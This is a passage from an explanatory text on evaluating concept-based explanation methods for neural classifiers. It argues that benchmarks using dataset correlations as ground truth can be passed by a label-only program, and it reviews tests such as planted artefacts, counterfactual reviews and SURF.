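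The three scores with asterisks are failures when judged by the dataset's correlation, but they are the only correct scores in the table if the networks ignore neckties. The evidence on whether the networks do so is missing. Painting the neckties out of some test photographs and recording the change in the non-blond score would provide it. This edit would be easier than most because a necktie is at the bottom of the picture, well away from the hair.

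### An explainer that never opens the network

Suppose a program reads the labels of the audit set and never runs the network. It outputs 1 for an attribute that is positively correlated with the class and 0 for one that is negatively correlated. For neckties and the non-blond class, it outputs 1.000 at every layer of every network, with no variation between runs. This is a perfect score on the necktie test, better than that of the separator vectors. The program would output the same score for an untrained network, or for one trained on photographs with every necktie painted out.

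If this label-only program passes a test, then passing doesn't show that an explanation method describes the network. The program's answers depend on the correlation in the audit set, so they are wrong only when correlation and use come apart:

| | The network uses the attribute | The network ignores the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| **Correlated with the class in the audit set** | Correct answer, so no test catches the program | False alarm. A test catches it by auditing a network known to ignore the attribute |
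| **Not correlated in the audit set** | Missed attribute. A test catches it by auditing a network known to use the attribute | Correct answer, so no test catches the program |

The necktie test belongs in the top row, but nobody knows in which column.

Other tests also use labels as the answer key. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, studied concept bottleneck models built from the concept vectors of an already trained network. One of their measures takes a concept's weights for all the bird species, $\theta_j$, and compares them with the annotators' values for the same concept and species, $V_j$:

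$$\rho_j = \frac{\theta_j \cdot V_j}{\|\theta_j\|\,\|V_j\|}.$$

They expect a value near 1 if the weights are meaningful. The label-only program would report $V_j$ and get exactly 1. A model that recognised birds by their plumage and ignored their bills would get a low value for bill shape, even though its small weights for bill shape were correct. The measure suits their stated aim of checking whether concepts match human understanding, but a high value isn't evidence that the model uses the concept.

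Another of their measures counts how many of the concepts ranked most important for a picture appear in it. In many cases, even the top-ranked concepts were absent. This is more worrying, because a horn that isn't there can't have led the model to classify the picture as a rhinoceros. But a model can rely on a concept's absence, as a gender classifier might rely on the absence of lipstick.

Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, used a reference that involves the network. To test explanations of a scene classifier, they predicted its class scores from human labels, using a form of regression that sets many weights to zero. They call this reference the Oracle and consider it the closest to ground truth. Before fitting it, they removed about 300 labels that named scenes, because explaining a scene by a scene makes little sense.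 The equivalent for a CelebA gender classifier would be to remove the Male label. The regression would then have to predict the Male score from beards, lipstick and baldness, even if the classifier used none of them, and a method that correctly gave them no importance would be penalized.

The Oracle's ranking also changed with the audit set. Piratla and colleagues ranked the concepts for the same classifier on two collections of photographs, and the Oracle's important concepts moved by an average of 41% of the list's length. TCAV's moved by the same amount, while those of their own method, U-ACE, moved by 19%. The classifier was the same both times, so the Oracle's ranking, which serves as the ground truth, must partly reflect the photographs.

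They also looked for known incidental features of 40 ImageNet classes, such as the door that often appears in pictures of doormats. U-ACE ranked the known feature among its top 50 of 2,020 candidate words for 36 of the classes. They note that this test measures how many known features the method finds, and that they have only anecdotal evidence about how many of its other findings are wrong. A program that used only information about which words go with which pictures might also do well on this test.

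### A planted correlation that the models seemed to ignore

Even a strong correlation that researchers have put into the data on purpose may have no effect on a model. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, planned to use Waterbirds to test sparse autoencoders. They would train a probe to recognise the type of bird from pictures in which the background usually matched it, remove the autoencoder features that carried the background, and see how much the probe improved. Their measure was

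$$\mathrm{SCR} = \frac{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{after removal}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{original}}}{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{balanced}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{original}}},$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_{\text{balanced}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained on pictures without the correlation. A value of 1 means that the removal repaired all the damage.

They dropped the measure because DINOv2, SigLIP and a third image network, ViT, did not seem to pick up the correlation. The formula divides by the accuracy gap between the original and balanced probes, which is close to zero when the correlation does no damage. If the original probe is 94% accurate and the balanced one 95%, a chance improvement of one percentage point moves the result from 0 to 1.

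Dhimoila and colleagues mention this in an appendix, without accuracy figures, and say they don't know the reason. It is still a useful warning, because many researchers assume that models rely on the background in Waterbirds. Networks trained directly on such pictures can rely on it heavily, as in the experiment with attention maps. Researchers therefore have to measure whether a particular model uses the background rather than infer it from the dataset.

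### Tags planted at a known rate

Planting an artefact gives the tester control over the correlation. In another experiment, Piratla and colleagues took photographs of cars and planes and put a letter, U or Z, in the top left corner of each. A car got a Z with probability $p$ and otherwise a U, while a plane got a U with probability $p$ and otherwise a Z. They trained one small network at each of three settings: $p = 0$ (every U was on a car), $p = 0.5$ (the letters carried no information) and $p = 1$ (every U was on a plane). As $p$ rises, the importance of U for the class "car" should fall from positive to negative. It did for U-ACE and the other methods, and the researchers took this as evidence that the explanations were faithful.

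This is a better test than the necktie one, because the letter is easy to see and at two of the settings it predicts the class perfectly. But the researchers still relied on how often they had planted the letters to infer that the networks used them, and a network can ignore even a strong correlation, as one did in the coloured-bars experiment. They could have tested this by replacing each U with a Z and counting how many predictions changed.

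The larger problem is that the researchers computed each explanation on pictures with the same mix of letters as the network's training set. The label-only program would therefore pass, because the correlation between U and "car" is 1 in the first set of pictures, 0 in the second and −1 in the third. Computing all three explanations on the $p = 0.5$ pictures would solve this. The program would then report no effect for any of the networks, whereas a method that describes the network should still find a positive effect for the first, none for the second and a negative effect for the third.

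Piratla and colleagues also tested for false alarms by adding up to 50 animal names to their list of 12 concepts. U-ACE still ranked the original concepts highly, while two competing methods ranked them lower as the number of animals grew. But animals are unrelated to cars and planes, so the test covers false alarms caused by noise, not the harder kind caused by correlation.

### Two networks and the same pictures

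BAM, a benchmark that Yang and Kim published in 2019, compares two networks on the same pictures of objects pasted into scenes. One network learns to name the object and the other learns to name the scene, so a dog should matter more to the first. The tester therefore knows which network the dog should matter more to, but not how much it should matter to either.

The label-only program could also pass this comparison if it is given both sets of target labels. The presence of a dog is perfectly correlated with the object label "dog", but if every object appears equally often in every scene, it is uncorrelated with the scene label. A test that the program would fail needs two networks that predict the same target and differ only in whether they use the attribute.

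Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built such pairs. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, with three artefacts: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. For some networks, they added an artefact to every training picture of one class, such as the hands of children before puberty. To check whether a network used the artefact, they computed a spurious score,

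$$\mathrm{SC}_j = P\big(\hat y(x') = j \mid \hat y(x) \neq j\big),$$

where $x'$ is the picture $x$ with the artefact added and $j$ is the class that had it in training. A score of 0.9 means that adding the tag moves 90% of the eligible pictures into that class. This has the same form as the probability of sufficiency, and it measures use by changing the picture, without any explanation method.

They called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85 for one of the artefacts, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for all of them. They then compared the explanations in three ways:

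- The known-signal measure checks whether the explanation of a spurious network identifies the artefact in pictures that contain it.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the two networks' explanations on pictures without the artefact. If these are very similar, an auditor who doesn't suspect the artefact gets no warning.
- The false-alarm measure compares their explanations on pictures with the artefact. If these are very similar, the normal network looks as though it relied on the artefact.

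The label-only program gives identical explanations for both networks, so it does as badly as possible on the false-alarm measure.

For the hand X-rays, the researchers computed TCAV scores for the artefacts and for six parts of the hand that radiologists inspect. TCAV distinguished the spurious networks from the normal ones when the researchers tested the tag or the stripes directly, but it had trouble with the blur. It produced few false alarms, while the heatmap methods produced more. On hand X-rays with a tag, the heatmaps of normal networks had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 with a map that marked only the tag. A similarity of 1 means the maps are identical, and the researchers regard 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate.

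TCAV's good result is hard to generalize to CelebA. A tester can paste a tag onto the hand of a person of any age, so the pictures used to define "tag" need not share anything else. CelebA's pictures of bald people, by contrast, nearly all show men. A harder test would be to define "tag" using only pictures of children's hands and check whether the normal network still got a neutral score. In the test of ICON with pasted microscope lenses, TCAV gave the lens high scores in a network trained without any pictures of lenses.

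A "normal" network can still respond to the artefact. A network with a spurious score of 0.08 switches its answer to the tagged class for 8% of the eligible pictures, and the score doesn't count output changes too small to switch the answer. Some of the apparent false alarms in the heatmaps may therefore reflect a real but weak response.

When the researchers left the artefact off the list of concepts, TCAV scores for the parts of the hand showed no statistically significant difference between the spurious and normal networks. This doesn't prove that the scores were the same, but an auditor looking only at those concepts would have had little reason for suspicion. Methods that find concepts automatically might help, but the one they examined depends on dividing images into segments, and the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

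### What people did with the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told only some participants about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Spurious network, not told | Spurious network, told |
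|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been warned and saw TCAV scores rejected the spurious network. This fits the other results, since people can use TCAV to confirm a suspicion about a visible artefact, but it gives them little help in forming one. The warning may also have made people more cautious in general. Their median rating for the normal network fell from 4 to 3 with TCAV and by the same amount with no explanation.

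The study measures whether people reached the right decision, which is closer to what an auditor needs than how similar two heatmaps are. But it used planted artefacts, which are easy to recognise as errors. A tag doesn't belong in a photograph of a dog, so anyone who sees it ranked highly knows something is wrong, but a high score for baldness in a gender classifier looks reasonable whether or not it is correct.

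### Counterfactuals written by people

For text, people can write the counterfactuals. CEBaB, a benchmark from 2022, contains short restaurant reviews and versions of them in which a person has changed one aspect: the food, service, ambience or noise. The tester runs a model on both versions, and an explanation method should predict the difference in the model's output.

The ground truth then comes from the model under test. If a model ignores noise, the correct effect of noise is zero, even if noisy restaurants usually get bad reviews, and the label-only program is wrong. Using human writers also avoids relying on a confounded image generator, although a person who changes "delicious" to "inedible" may change the tone of the whole review as well as its description of the food. The closest equivalent for faces is a controlled photo session, which is much more expensive than rewriting a sentence.

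### Rebuilding the output from the explanation

Another approach needs neither planted artefacts nor edited pictures. If an explanation describes how a network reaches its output, it should be possible to calculate the output from the explanation. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, turn this into a measure called SURF. It applies to methods that find concept vectors without labels and give each one an importance for every class. For class $i$, SURF calculates

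$$\hat y_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\,P_k(h),$$

where $P_k(h)$ is the amount of concept $k$ in the last layer's activations $h$ and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance. It then compares $\hat y_i$ with the network's real class scores, and also compares the two sets of class probabilities. The error in the probabilities runs from 0 to 1.

Kumar and Ahuja wanted to avoid tests that delete a concept and record how much the network's performance falls. It is unclear which value removes one concept without affecting others, and deletion may produce activations unlike any from a real picture. Both objections also apply to subtracting a concept vector from the activations.

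SURF was tested on a perfect explanation, the network's own last-layer weights, and on deliberately worsened versions of it. The error in the probabilities was 0 for the perfect explanation, 0.862 with random importances, and 0.883 when the vectors were random too. Two earlier measures failed this check. One gave an error of 0 with random importances because it doesn't use the importances. The other gave 0.865 for the perfect explanation and 0.125 for the completely random one. The label-only necktie test would also fail, because its result doesn't depend on what happens inside the network.

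They then applied SURF to existing methods and judged none of them faithful. In a network that predicts CelebA's attributes, the average error in the class scores ranged from 2.83 to 7.75 across six methods. Class scores have no fixed scale, so these figures are easier to compare with each other than to interpret alone. The method with the smallest error still reached 96.6% accuracy on the attributes, so an explanation can lead to the right yes-or-no answers even when the scores behind them are wrong.

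SURF would catch some false alarms caused by correlation, but it becomes less sensitive as the correlation gets stronger. The earlier classifier gives every man a Male score of +4 and every woman −4. If an explanation attributes this score to baldness alone, the rebuilt score is +4 for bald people and −4 for everyone else. That is wrong for about 40% of CelebA's training images, with an average error of about 3.2. If the explanation attributes the score to lipstick alone, the rebuilt score is wrong for only about 12% of the images, with an average error of about 1.0. An explanation that combined lipstick, makeup, beards and neckties would probably have an even lower error, although the classifier might use none of them.

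Choosing different pictures can restore some of the sensitivity. In an audit set with equal numbers of men and women with and without lipstick, the lipstick explanation would be wrong for half of the pictures, and its average error would rise to 4. CelebA has enough men with lipstick for a small set like this, but not enough bald women for a similar set on baldness.

SURF cannot detect that a concept vector has the wrong name, whichever pictures are used, because its calculation ignores names. Suppose the explanation contains the exact direction that the classifier uses to tell men from women, but calls it "no lipstick". The rebuilt scores match the real ones for every picture, so SURF reports an error of 0. To find the mistake, someone would have to add lipstick to a face and see whether the activations move along that direction.
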